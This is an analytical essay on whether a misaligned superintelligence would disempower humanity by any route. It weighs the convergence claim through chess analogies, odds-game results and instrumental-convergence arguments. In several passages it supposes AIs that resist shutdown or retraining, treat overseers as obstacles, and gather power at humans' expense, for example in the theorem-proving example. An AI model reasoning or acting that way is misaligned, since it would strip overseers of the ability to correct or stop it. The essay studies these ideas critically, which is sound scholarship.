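# Whether a superintelligent AI takeover would reliably end in human disempowerment, whatever route it took

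## The claim and the argument behind it

Some researchers expect that an AI far more capable than humanity, if built with anything like today's methods, would end human control over the future and probably kill everyone. They also say nobody can predict how it would do this. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the fullest recent defence of both claims in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Little, Brown and Company, September 2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI for about two decades, and Soares is its president.

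Yudkowsky and Soares reconcile the two statements by distinguishing predictions about the details of a process from predictions about its outcome. They call these "Hard Calls and Easy Calls", the heading of both the book's introduction and the opening page of its online supplement, *Resources for Introduction*. Hard calls concern details such as which breakthroughs will come and in what order, which are as unpredictable as the weather a month from now. Easy calls concern the outcome. "When almost all pathways have the same endpoint, that endpoint is predictable," they write in *Why did you pick this setup?*, also in the supplement. The book's standard comparison, repeated in AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that a person who plays the chess program Stockfish will lose, though nobody can predict the moves.

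The middle part of the book tells one detailed story about an AI called Sable, which Yudkowsky and Soares insist is not a forecast. *Resources for Part II* explains that each turn in such a story may be plausible by itself, but a few turns are enough to make the whole story improbable. (If ten independent details each have a 70 per cent chance of being right, there is less than a 3 per cent chance that all ten are.) Yudkowsky and Soares also sketch other ways the story could begin. A breakthrough in long-term memory, or in learning from less data, might produce much more general AIs. Progress might stall for years, and people might say the bubble has popped, before somebody finds a better algorithm. Or there might be no breakthrough, and AI might spread slowly through the whole economy while people patch its misbehaviour, until on some otherwise ordinary day coordinated AIs become able to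 cut humans out if they try. The thesis is that these very different beginnings lead to similar endings, and Yudkowsky and Soares base it on the general arguments in the first part of the book, not on any of the stories.

An earlier version of the idea appears in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which discussed "prepotent" AI, meaning AI that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that humans could not stop. *ARCHES* argued that humans could not survive in most possible future states of the Earth, so a prepotent AI released without any effort to make it safe would probably bring about a state they could not survive. This argument is about end states, whereas the book's is about the paths to them. An opponent could accept one without the other, for example by agreeing that most arrangements of the planet would kill people but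 denying that an AI would have many ways to gain the power to rearrange it.

### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

A *superintelligence* is an AI that greatly outperforms humans, both individually and collectively, at nearly all mental tasks, including planning, science and strategy. An AI that beats every individual expert may not qualify, because it could still fall short of what millions of people achieve through firms, armies and universities. MIRI's *The Problem*, an online introduction to the subject, similarly describes AI that substantially surpasses humans "in all capacities, including economic, scientific, and military ones". A *misaligned* AI pursues ends its developers did not intend and would reject, though it need not be hostile. In an *AI takeover*, one or more misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over the world without humans' agreement. A *route* is a way they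 could gain that power, such as through superior technology or economic dependence.

*Human disempowerment* is humanity's permanent loss of meaningful influence over its own future, whether or not people survive. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), compares it to the situation of chimpanzees. Chimpanzees still exist, but how they live and whether they survive depend on human goals that they cannot affect. *Extinction* is narrower and means the death of every human being. The book's thesis, called the *convergence claim* here, is that nearly all routes open to a misaligned superintelligence end in human disempowerment or extinction.

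That "or" covers a good deal of ground. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three endpoints:

- **Extinction.** No living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- **Irreversible collapse.** People may survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to maintain or rebuild a viable civilisation.
- **Permanent disempowerment.** People may be numerous and even prosperous, but they have no meaningful say in where civilisation goes and no realistic means of getting one back.

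Evidence for extinction, irreversible collapse or disempowerment is not evidence for the other two, because each has a difficult step of its own. Showing that an AI could shut down every power grid on Earth would be strong evidence that AI could cause an enormous disaster. But people live scattered across the planet and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, so an argument for extinction would still need a further mechanism that reached the survivors. An argument for irreversible collapse would need a reason why the survivors could never rebuild, and as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible. People often hand decisions to others and lose nothing lasting as long as they can take the decisions back, so an argument for disempowerment would need to show that they permanently lose that ability, which could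 happen even if the grids kept running.

Extinction would disempower humans, but humans could be disempowered without going extinct, and they could go extinct without an AI takeover. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans by whether a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself or no one intended it. In several of these cases humans use AI to kill, and no AI needs to have held power over the world. Showing that AI makes some weapon of mass killing easier to build would therefore bear on extinction but might not affect the convergence claim.

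The literature often groups these outcomes together. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) surveys expert statements and calls the view that humanity will lose control of superintelligence the "extinction doctrine". Amadori, Behrens and colleagues acknowledge that the label is loose, because the doctrine also covers futures in which people survive the collapse of civilisation or live on in subjugation. They keep it because extinction is the outcome this school most often predicts, and because they regard the others as comparable in magnitude and just as irrevocable. Grouping the outcomes for these reasons may be fair when assessing how much is at stake, but it hides a disagreement about what will happen.

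The definition of "takeover" also settles part of the question. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, Bales (2024) takes it to mean that AI systems seize power in a way that leads to human disempowerment, so every takeover disempowers humanity by definition. The definition given above has nearly the same effect, because if AIs hold effectively all power, humans hold effectively none, and we can only argue about whether the arrangement lasts. Bales avoids this problem by separating AI systems gaining power from humans losing it. He mostly assumes that AI systems will acquire substantial power, such as money or control over widely useful technologies, and asks whether humans would then lose theirs. The definitions still leave open whether an attempted takeover would succeed, whether that depends on the route, and whether people would survive it.

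### The argument in five premises

Without its stories and analogies, the case for the convergence claim comes down to a chain:

1. Somebody builds a superintelligence, using methods much like the present ones.
2. Its goals are not the goals its developers meant it to have.
3. Those goals conflict with continued human control, so that taking power would serve them.
4. At least one working route to decisive power is open to it, and it finds that route.
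5. The result is permanent.

If all five hold, humanity is permanently disempowered. The book's title makes the stronger claim that everyone dies. That requires an additional step, that whatever the AI then does with its power makes human survival impossible.

Premise 1 is the "if" in the title, with a condition that the title leaves out. MIRI makes the claim about superintelligence that researchers build "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". Under current methods, developers start with billions of random numbers, called weights, and an automatic process repeatedly adjusts each one slightly until the system gives good outputs. In AI Frontiers' summary of the book's point, this is more like growing a plant than designing a machine, because it works without anybody understanding why. MIRI's researchers accept that it must be possible in principle to build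 AI without these defects, but they treat that as a hope for some later time. The claim therefore doesn't cover a world that holds off on building superintelligence, or one that first learns to build it in some quite different way. *The Problem*, which MIRI posted in February 2025 and which its staff wrote independently of the book, also states the claim a little less strongly than the book's cover does. It calls human extinction "the expected outcome", which allows for exceptions.

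The condition matters most for premise 2, on the AI's goals. If developers cannot determine a system's goals from its weights, they can only train its visible behaviour and hope that it also acquires the right goals. Greater capability would not fix this by itself. Yudkowsky and Soares observe in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* that two minds excellent at both predicting and steering the world will tend to agree in their predictions but may steer it to entirely different places.

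Premise 3 does not require malice. In MIRI's example, an AI is trying to move a ball up a hill, and a person who gets in the way counts as an obstacle, like a wall. A person who wants to switch the AI off or retrain it for another task is also an obstacle.

Premise 4 relies on the distinction between hard and easy calls. The premise is that at least one route exists, whichever it may be. An AI seeking power needs only one, while people trying to stop it have to close every route that would work. Premise 5 is that nobody could reverse the outcome. The school that Amadori and colleagues describe generally holds that once somebody activates a misaligned superintelligence, humans can never reassert control over it or change its goals.

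Readers of the book have divided its case up in other ways. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a magazine review by a critic who shares about half of the authors' views, finds three premises that they defend at length:

- A superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to.
- It would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect.
- All existing plans for preventing this will fail.

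The reviewer identifies two more claims that recur throughout the book with hardly any argument behind them. One is that nobody can, in the near term, build a superintelligence without giving it the power to develop and pursue long-term goals. The other is that it makes no sense to wait for further warning signs before acting.

The prediction doesn't depend on the assumption about waiting, which concerns how governments should respond. But premises 2 and 3 both depend on the assumption about long-term goals. The reviewer suggests that many people who are relaxed about superintelligence picture a much better version of ChatGPT, which answers questions superbly and has no projects of its own, rather than a rogue machine that humans outwit. Such a system would have no long-term goals, so it couldn't have the wrong ones. MIRI argues elsewhere that solving problems over a long time horizon is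 essentially the same as goal-oriented behaviour, so a system that could complete large projects would already have the long-term goals that the argument requires.

### An academic version

Dung's paper presents the case as a deductive argument. He argues that by 2100, humanity will be capable of building AI that could permanently disempower it. If humanity can build such AI, somebody will, because the commercial and military incentives are strong and the necessary ideas and computing power spread to more and more actors. If such AI exists, some of it will be misaligned. Some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity, because power and resources are useful for almost any goal, a thesis known as *instrumental convergence*. If an AI capable of disempowering humanity tries to do so, it will succeed.

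The last step is the safest, though it looks like the boldest. Dung defines "capable" so that an AI is capable of something only if it would succeed whenever it tried. This makes the final premise almost a tautology, as he says himself; it could fail only if the AI were built before 2100 but won after that. All the doubt about whether an AI could beat humanity therefore concerns the claim at the start of the argument, that humans can build something that strong. Dung supports that claim by pointing to how humans came to dominate other mammals, and to advantages that AI has over people whatever its level of intelligence. Signals travel far faster in hardware than in neurons, and machines do not tire. Training a leading model also takes much more computing power than running one, so a developer who can train a powerful system can probably run hundreds of thousands of copies at once.

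Dung's argument has less to prove than the book's in one respect, because it does not need superintelligence. He thinks AI that outdoes humans in only some areas that bring power, such as hacking, military strategy or persuasion, could be enough in many cases. But Dung also has to show that somebody will build sufficiently powerful AI this century, as he argues, while Yudkowsky and Soares only say what would follow if somebody did.

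Dung also invites readers to use the argument to calculate a probability. If someone gives each of the first four premises an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, and treats the fifth as certain, the result is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. He regards such a figure as a minimum because the premises leave out some other routes to the same outcome, such as a person deliberately setting an AI on humanity.

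The deduction concludes only that humans would be disempowered. Dung believes that extinction is the most likely form of disempowerment, for three separate reasons: an AI could put the space and resources that people need to other uses, killing everyone would be a simple way to prevent interference, and it is hard to see why an AI that did not rely on human labour would keep people alive. A reader could accept all five of his premises and still reject all three reasons.

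## Predicting the result without predicting the moves

The fourth premise requires confidence that a superintelligence would find some working route to power, even though nobody can say which one. The book compares this to playing chess against Stockfish, where people are sure they would lose but can't predict the program's moves. Anyone who could predict them would play as well as Stockfish, which is far stronger than any human. Most people facing Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player, would be just as unable to predict the moves and nearly as sure of the result. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, another page of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares extend the point to AIs that act in the world. They argue that the smarter such an AI is, the harder it is to predict exactly what it will do, but the easier it is to predict that it will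 achieve whatever it was aiming for.

### From Vinge to the 2025 book

The idea grew out of a gloomier one, Vernor Vinge's conclusion that extrapolation breaks down once a writer imagines minds greater than human ones. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The magazine editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge's account appears in *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. In *Technological Singularity* (1993) he wrote that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future".

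If nobody can know anything about minds greater than ours, nobody can know that they would defeat us, so complete unpredictability would undermine the convergence claim as much as its opponents' case. Some of Vinge's readers thought he had overstated the unpredictability, and *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) collects their replies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light and arrange matter according to whatever values it had. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that the laws of physics would at least exclude some futures.

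Yudkowsky gave a more general reply in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He imagines the chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. A weak player trying to predict either man's next move can only guess the move that looks best to a weak player, so the guesses for Kasparov and Mr. G are identical. Yudkowsky argues that believing Kasparov is better is a belief about how the game will end, which puts more probability on the enormous class of final positions in which Kasparov has won.

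His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict a single turn and does not need to know where in the city they start, but he can predict that they will arrive. To predict this, he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the city, and plans well enough to get there.

A reader of the essay objected that a pinball's path is as hard to predict as Kasparov's moves, yet everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom, and gravity isn't intelligent. Another reader answered that someone who knows the chance of each bounce can calculate from those chances alone that the ball will reach the bottom. To predict that Kasparov will win, this reader argued, a weak player has to know that he is trying to win, as well as the chances they put on each move.

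Arbital calls being less sure of a capable agent's actions and more sure of their result *Vingean uncertainty*. *Vinge's Principle*, also on Arbital, states that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play.

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, offers a proof of something close to this rule. If a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict all its decisions.

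The proof is short but needs a qualification, which a reader of Arbital's article supplied. In principle, a person could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its calculations with pencil and paper, without becoming any better at chess. The rule must therefore be limited to what people can predict unaided and in the time available, which is probably all that matters in a real contest. Yampolskiy's conclusion is also narrower than his title suggests. He denies only that anyone can predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and he allows for statistical predictions that do better than chance. The proof does not rule out a confident forecast of the outcome, and the 2025 book's hard and easy calls rely on this difference between predicting moves and predicting outcomes.

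### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

It is still odd that a person can be sure how a game will end but unsure of every move, since the moves determine the ending. Arbital explains this by comparing Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in their 1997 match, with an imaginary player called RandomBlue.

1. On each turn, you write down a probability for every legal move that Deep Blue might make. If you know nothing about chess and there are 20 legal moves, you can give each one 5 per cent.
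2. RandomBlue faces the same position and picks its move by lottery, using the probabilities you have just written down.
3. Your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players, in every position.
4. You nevertheless expect Deep Blue to beat you, and you expect to have a good chance against RandomBlue.

A simplified game shows how you can predict the result without predicting the moves. Suppose each turn offers two sensible moves, one that keeps a winning position and one that throws it away, and you cannot tell which is which. You give each move a 50 per cent chance of being played, whether the player is Deep Blue or RandomBlue, which chooses by tossing a coin. Over ten turns, Deep Blue chooses correctly every time because it can tell the moves apart, while RandomBlue has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so.

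The difference comes from what a choice reveals. RandomBlue's lottery reveals nothing about a move, which is exactly as good as you thought it was before the draw. Deep Blue plays a move *a* because, by its own calculation, *a* has a better chance of winning than every alternative. Learning that *a* came out ahead of all its rivals in a good calculation is a reason to think better of *a*. In symbols:

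P(win | Deep Blue chose *a*) > P(win | *a* was drawn at random)

The two sides would be equal only if you already knew how good *a* was. They differ most when the move surprises you. If RandomBlue plays a move to which you gave 2 per cent, the lottery has probably landed on a bad move and you can expect to win sooner. If Deep Blue plays it, you have probably missed something, and your chances are worse than you thought. Yudkowsky and Soares add that this is possible because nobody can work out everything that follows from the rules of chess. A stronger player knows more of those consequences, and a surprising move reveals one of them to you.

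All of this assumes that Deep Blue is skilled. If you didn't know which of the two players you were facing, you couldn't tell from the next move, because by construction both make each move with the same probability as far as you can judge. You would have to see how the position turned out or look up the player's past results. Confidence in the outcome has to come from evidence of skill, and baffling moves are not evidence that a player is skilled.

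### What a lead is worth

In chess the evidence of skill is a rating. Players gain and lose rating points according to their results, and the Elo formula, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, converts a difference in ratings into a forecast:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here *d* is the stronger player's lead in points and *E* is their expected score per game, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half. With no lead, *E* is 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76. For a lead of 800 points, −d/400 is −2 and 10^(−2) is 0.01, so *E* is 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

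The result is easier to predict when the gap in skill is larger, but even a huge lead leaves some room for upsets. ChessBase's *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (2026) describes a game from the Asian Esports Chess Cup in which Pakornnarong Liukasemsarn, a young Thai player, beat Andrey Esipenko, one of the world's elite grandmasters. At their rating gap of roughly 800 points, the formula predicts that the weaker player will score about one point in a hundred games. People play many thousands of games each year, so some upsets like this will happen. They don't refute the forecast, but they are a reason not to call it certain.

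### From the board to the world

The result of a chess game is easy to forecast because the rules are fixed and known to both players, the two sides start with equal forces, everyone knows what each player is trying to achieve, and ratings are based on a long record of games. A contest between humanity and a superintelligence would have none of these features, and the differences would not all favour the same side.

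Open-ended rules probably favour the more intelligent side. Someone playing against Stockfish knows every move the program is allowed to make, whereas *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes agents that can win by using facts their opponents do not have. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house would understand running river water over its surfaces, but could not recognise a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution.

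The essay *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws a more modest lesson from chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy, and became far stronger than any person. Yet it rediscovered openings that people have played for centuries rather than finding a secret shortcut to victory, and experts can usually see the point of its moves. The essay predicts that a superintelligence would likewise do familiar things faster and more efficiently. It would still have to obey the conservation of energy and would still need power stations and supply lines.

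It is fair to warn against treating intelligence as magic, and some things, such as the weather a year ahead, may defeat any forecaster. But an AI does not need magic to win, and AlphaZero beat everyone by doing familiar things better. A commenter on the essay also pointed out that chess is only one example. Perfect play gains nothing against a competent human in noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) but a great deal in chess, mostly through methods that people can follow. The board game go allows more strategies still, and a trend across the three games would suggest that superior intelligence matters more as the range of possible strategies grows. However, three board games are weak evidence for a trend, and none of them starts one player with far greater forces than the other.

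The missing record is the more serious gap. A superintelligence is ahead of humans by definition, whereas Stockfish's lead has been measured. That definition gives it the equivalent of the friend's skill as a driver, but not necessarily the friend's knowledge of the city. It might have read nearly everything people have written, but it could not have learned to take over the world the way chess engines learn to play well, by practising thousands of times and learning from the failures.

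### Chess with missing pieces

Chess can help measure only one of these differences, the inequality of forces. When players of very different strength want an even game, the stronger one starts without some pieces, which is called giving odds. Games in which engines give odds to strong humans are therefore a small test of how far skill makes up for a shortage of resources.

Joshi's *Search-contempt* (2025) notes that before 2023 even the top chess engines could not consistently beat players rated above 2000, well below grandmaster level, in odds games, where the engine starts with fewer pieces. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, then set out to build versions for odds games. In March 2024 a standard Leela network, playing without one knight, lost heavily to the grandmaster David Navara. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) records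 that in December 2024 a network trained for odds games beat Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes a more lopsided match, in which the specialised network won 14 of 18 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman and lost two.

Joshi explains part of what had held engines back. A normal engine assumes that its opponent will find the best replies. When it starts without a queen, those replies refute everything it tries, so it has little basis for preferring moves that a human would find hard to answer. Joshi tested a normal engine at queen odds against a fixed opponent. Examining 800 positions per move instead of 100 raised its share of wins from 23 to 35 per cent, but examining 20,000 lowered it to 25 per cent, because the engine was planning for better replies than its opponent would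 find. Joshi then changed the search so that, after a certain point, the engine stops improving the replies it expects and keeps assuming that its opponent will make mistakes. With this change, it won 82 per cent of its games at 20,000 positions per move and gained about 150 rating points in online games against humans.

Humans do much better when they have time to think. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who tunes the Leela odds programs, reported two contests at knight odds within days of each other in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). Joel Benjamin, a former US champion, had an hour per game plus 30 seconds per move, and won narrowly. Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, had three minutes plus two seconds per move, and won none of his nine games. Hikaru Nakamura, another of the world's best players, did little better at that speed,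 winning his first game at knight odds and then losing 13 of the other 15 (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). Kaufman (2025) reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura expected an extra rook to make more of a difference than it did.

In November 2025 a club in Jerusalem held slow games with prize money in which Leela started without a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares the results with earlier blitz games and estimates that the extra time was worth about 600 rating points to the humans. Leela moved at blitz speed throughout. No human won with less than 97 per cent accuracy, as measured by Stockfish. The handicap became too large against one top player when Leela gave up its queen and the player gave up only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) offered $300 to the first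 strong titled player who could beat the program over 30 consecutive blitz games. Several grandmasters tried, and only Jeffery Xiong succeeded.

| Leela plays without | Human opponent | Human's time | Leela's score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight (standard network) | Navara, March 2024 | Mostly 3 min + 2 s per move | 3–7 | Leela Chess Zero |
| Knight | Liang, December 2024 | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 9.5–4.5 | Leela Chess Zero |
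| Knight | Benjamin, January 2025 | 60 min + 30 s | 3.5–4.5 | Kaufman |
| Knight | Caruana, January 2025 | 3 min + 2 s | 8.5–0.5 | Kaufman |
| Rook | Nakamura, mid-2025 | 3 min + 2 s | 9.5–4.5 | Kaufman |
| Rook | Jerusalem field, average rating 2166, November 2025 | 90 min + 30 s | 22–9 | Leela Chess Zero |
| Queen, for a knight | Xiong, March 2026 | 3 min + 1 s | 14–20 | Leela Chess Zero |
| Queen | Players rated over 3000 at one-minute chess on Lichess, to January 2025 | 1 min | 363–83 | Kaufman |

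The Elo formula can also be used to estimate a rating difference from a score. In the last row, Leela took 363 points from 446 games, or 81 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of 256 Elo points over some of the fastest players on the site.

Results from open online play call for more caution than those from organised matches. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of games on Lichess, suggests that they overstate the engine's strength, because players who start winning tend to stop or move to a harder handicap, while those who keep losing stay interested and carry on.

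These games show that people can badly misjudge how much a material advantage is worth. The Effective Altruism Forum essay had estimated that each pawn is worth about 200 rating points. Losing a queen would then lower AlphaZero's rating from roughly 3500 to 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should "reliably crush" it. But Leela Chess Zero's Jerusalem report puts the break-even point at queen odds in blitz close to the level of an international master, around 2400. If slow play lowers Leela's rating by the same 600 points at queen odds as at rook odds, its strength there would be about 1800. A grandmaster would still win easily, as the essay predicted, but the estimate was several hundred points too low for slow games and about 900 too low for blitz, at least for an engine trained to play at odds. No one could have found the right figure from even games, because the main change between Navara's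 match and Liang's was that Leela had trained for the handicap.

Even so, people with an extra queen and enough time to use it can beat Leela, the strongest odds engine. They do it by trading pieces. Each trade leaves Leela with fewer possible tricks, until a careful amateur can check every reply it has. The side with more resources wins by simplifying the game until skill no longer matters much. Whether humans could do anything similar to a superintelligence depends on what each side would hold, and we have no way to compare an extra queen with, say, control of the world's power stations.

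### Where the inference fails

Superior intelligence gives no advantage in a small enough game. A person who knows the basic strategy for noughts and crosses will always draw against a superintelligence, so Arbital excludes domains that are both extremely simple and closed from Vingean uncertainty. Yudkowsky warns that a game that looks closed may not be, since a program that could turn its own circuits into a radio and reach the internet might pay a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face. Anyone who argues that a domain is too simple for an AI to win in must therefore also show that the AI cannot leave it.

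Large games can contain hopeless positions too. Intelligence can't save a chess player who will be checkmated next move whatever they do. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that even an arbitrarily smart agent could not turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals, because people know the rules of chemistry and where they come from. An intelligent agent can only choose among the options that exist. Another commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* compared the airport example to a thermostat, which makes a room's temperature predictable although nobody can say when the heating will switch on. That prediction fails if the heater is too small for a very cold night, because the room will stay cold even if the heating never switches off.

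Not knowing the agent's goal also weakens the forecast. If the friend at the wheel secretly wants Yudkowsky to miss his flight, skilful driving makes him less likely to arrive on time. This problem doesn't arise in chess, because everyone knows that Stockfish is trying to win. For an AI in the world, Vingean uncertainty supports at most the prediction that the AI will get what it wants, and whether that excludes human control depends on its goals. But an observer may not need to know those goals in full. Arbital gives the example of a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. People who found it could work out that it carried energy efficiently without knowing what the energy was for. Similarly, they might predict that an AI would gather resources without knowing what it would do with them.

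Finally, the forecast is no more reliable than the estimate of the lead. Suppose you think an opponent is equally likely to be 800 points stronger than you or your equal. Its expected score is the average of 0.99 and 0.5, or about 0.75. Almost all the doubt in that figure comes from not knowing which opponent you face. The convergence claim removes some of this doubt by assuming superintelligence at the start, but greater intelligence does not guarantee an advantage in the contest. The odds games show that this advantage also depends on each side's resources, how long people have to respond, and whether the stronger player has learned to exploit its particular opponent.

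Critics of the convergence claim often object that nobody can say how the AI would win. Given Vingean uncertainty, demanding a detailed takeover plan is a mistake, like refusing to believe that Stockfish will beat you at chess until somebody lists its winning moves. (Whether a claim that needs no plan can ever be proved wrong is a separate objection.) But Vingean uncertainty gives no reason to think that the AI can win. If Stockfish had only its king and its opponent had a full set of pieces, most people still could not reliably predict the king's next move, yet Stockfish could not win, because a bare king cannot give checkmate.

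## Whether almost any goal would bring an AI into conflict with humans

Even if a superintelligence achieved all its goals, humans would lose control only if their control interfered with those goals. Nobody knows what the goals would be, so the convergence claim holds only if human control would interfere with nearly all the likely ones. The usual argument for this is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed the idea in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in 2012.

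In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares count an AI as wanting something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. This use of "wanting" doesn't imply that the AI has feelings.

### From a harmless goal to a conflict

Proving mathematical theorems is about as harmless a goal as an AI could have. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, use it to show why an AI might want money. The example can carry the whole argument:

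1. With more money, the AI could hire research assistants and buy computers to search for proofs. There are always more theorems, so more money always helps.
2. The AI will prove nothing if somebody switches it off, and very little if somebody retrains it for other work. It therefore has a reason to keep running and to keep its goal.
3. Humans own the money, the computers and the power stations. They are also the ones who might switch the AI off, retrain it or build a rival.
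4. The AI would therefore prove more theorems if humans could neither withhold resources nor interfere.

The same steps work for making paperclips or profits. They fail for a few goals, such as doing nothing, so Bales and colleagues state the thesis for a wide variety of goals, not all goals.

Two goals can conflict even when they look compatible. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Everything could be a red cube, but the two people become rivals if either project might fail for lack of energy. Plentiful energy elsewhere in the universe would do little to prevent such a conflict. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans have plenty of land but still destroy chimpanzee habitat, because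 they can keep their own land and take more. An AI would give up only a little by leaving humans alone, but it would still need a reason to do so.

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, where intelligence means skill at finding means to ends. On this view, an AI clever enough to beat humanity could still pursue an aim as stupid as endless theorem-proving. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept that the thesis may be true of this kind of intelligence. But they argue that an AI could threaten humanity only if it had a richer kind, which would include reflecting on its goals and revising them. Bales and colleagues reply that people have threatened large parts of humanity without doing this.

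The argument so far shows that an AI has a reason to want humans out of the way, but it doesn't establish how strong that reason is. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that the human ability to override an AI disadvantages it whatever its goal, but concedes that knowing only the direction of this effect yields "an incentive, not a prediction".

### Three claims under one name

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that often go by the name of instrumental convergence:

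- Power would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to seek power.
- They would be likely to seek so much of it that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The convergence claim needs the last of these, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He argues that even the second does not follow from the first, because agents have more than one goal. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Most people seek some money, far fewer seek it at great expense to others, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. He thinks fear of failure only partly explains this, because most people find world domination unappealing.

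Yudkowsky and Soares think that people's modesty comes more from a lack of options. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they describe asking people who deny having vast ambitions whether they would at least consider wiping out malaria if a friendly genie granted wishes and listed all the side effects first. The question suggests that ordinary people would change the world if it were easy. But wiping out malaria takes nobody's control away, so it is a weak answer to the bank robbery example.

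### What the theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to formalize instrumental convergence mathematically. The best-known result is by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). As a simple example, suppose an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state for good, or stay on and settle in any of three other states. If four different rewards are assigned to the four states at random, the shutdown state gets the highest reward only a quarter of the time, so a patient agent does better by staying on three times out of four. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this and conjectured that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

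Thorstad replies with a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with, say, ten connected states called Dreamland, where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. The highest reward now falls in Dreamland in ten shuffles out of thirteen. If the original reasoning is sound, most agents would go to Dreamland, and developers could easily retire them this way. But if a sophisticated agent would notice that all ten states are equivalent, counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour.

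His other objection is that nobody acquires goals by shuffling the values they assign to outcomes. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would greatly increase the number of shuffles that favour crime, but it would not make him any more likely to have grown up a criminal. This objection to the theorem seems right. Yudkowsky and Soares separately expect strange goals because developers can't choose a system's goals with present methods, but they have to defend that as a claim about training. Bales and colleagues likewise conclude that both sides should pay more attention to the goals future systems are likely to have. They make the same complaint about Dmitri Gallow, a leading critic of instrumental convergence, whose negative results assume that an AI's desires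 are a random sample of all possible desires.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives a more general treatment. Tarsney considers agents that maximise expected utility, meaning they choose whatever gives the best average result by their own scoring of outcomes, and assumes almost nothing about the scores. Roughly, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes and of probabilities for them. Tarsney proves that, on some natural ways of making this definition precise, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position.

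He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options in this way. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1 in 4, leaving each of the others at 1 in 12. An agent that finds nine outcomes fine and one terrible will choose A, since B leaves a 1 in 12 chance of the terrible one. An agent that likes only one outcome will choose B, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance of that outcome, compared with 1 in 9 under A. We can't say which option an agent is more likely to take without knowing something about its goals.

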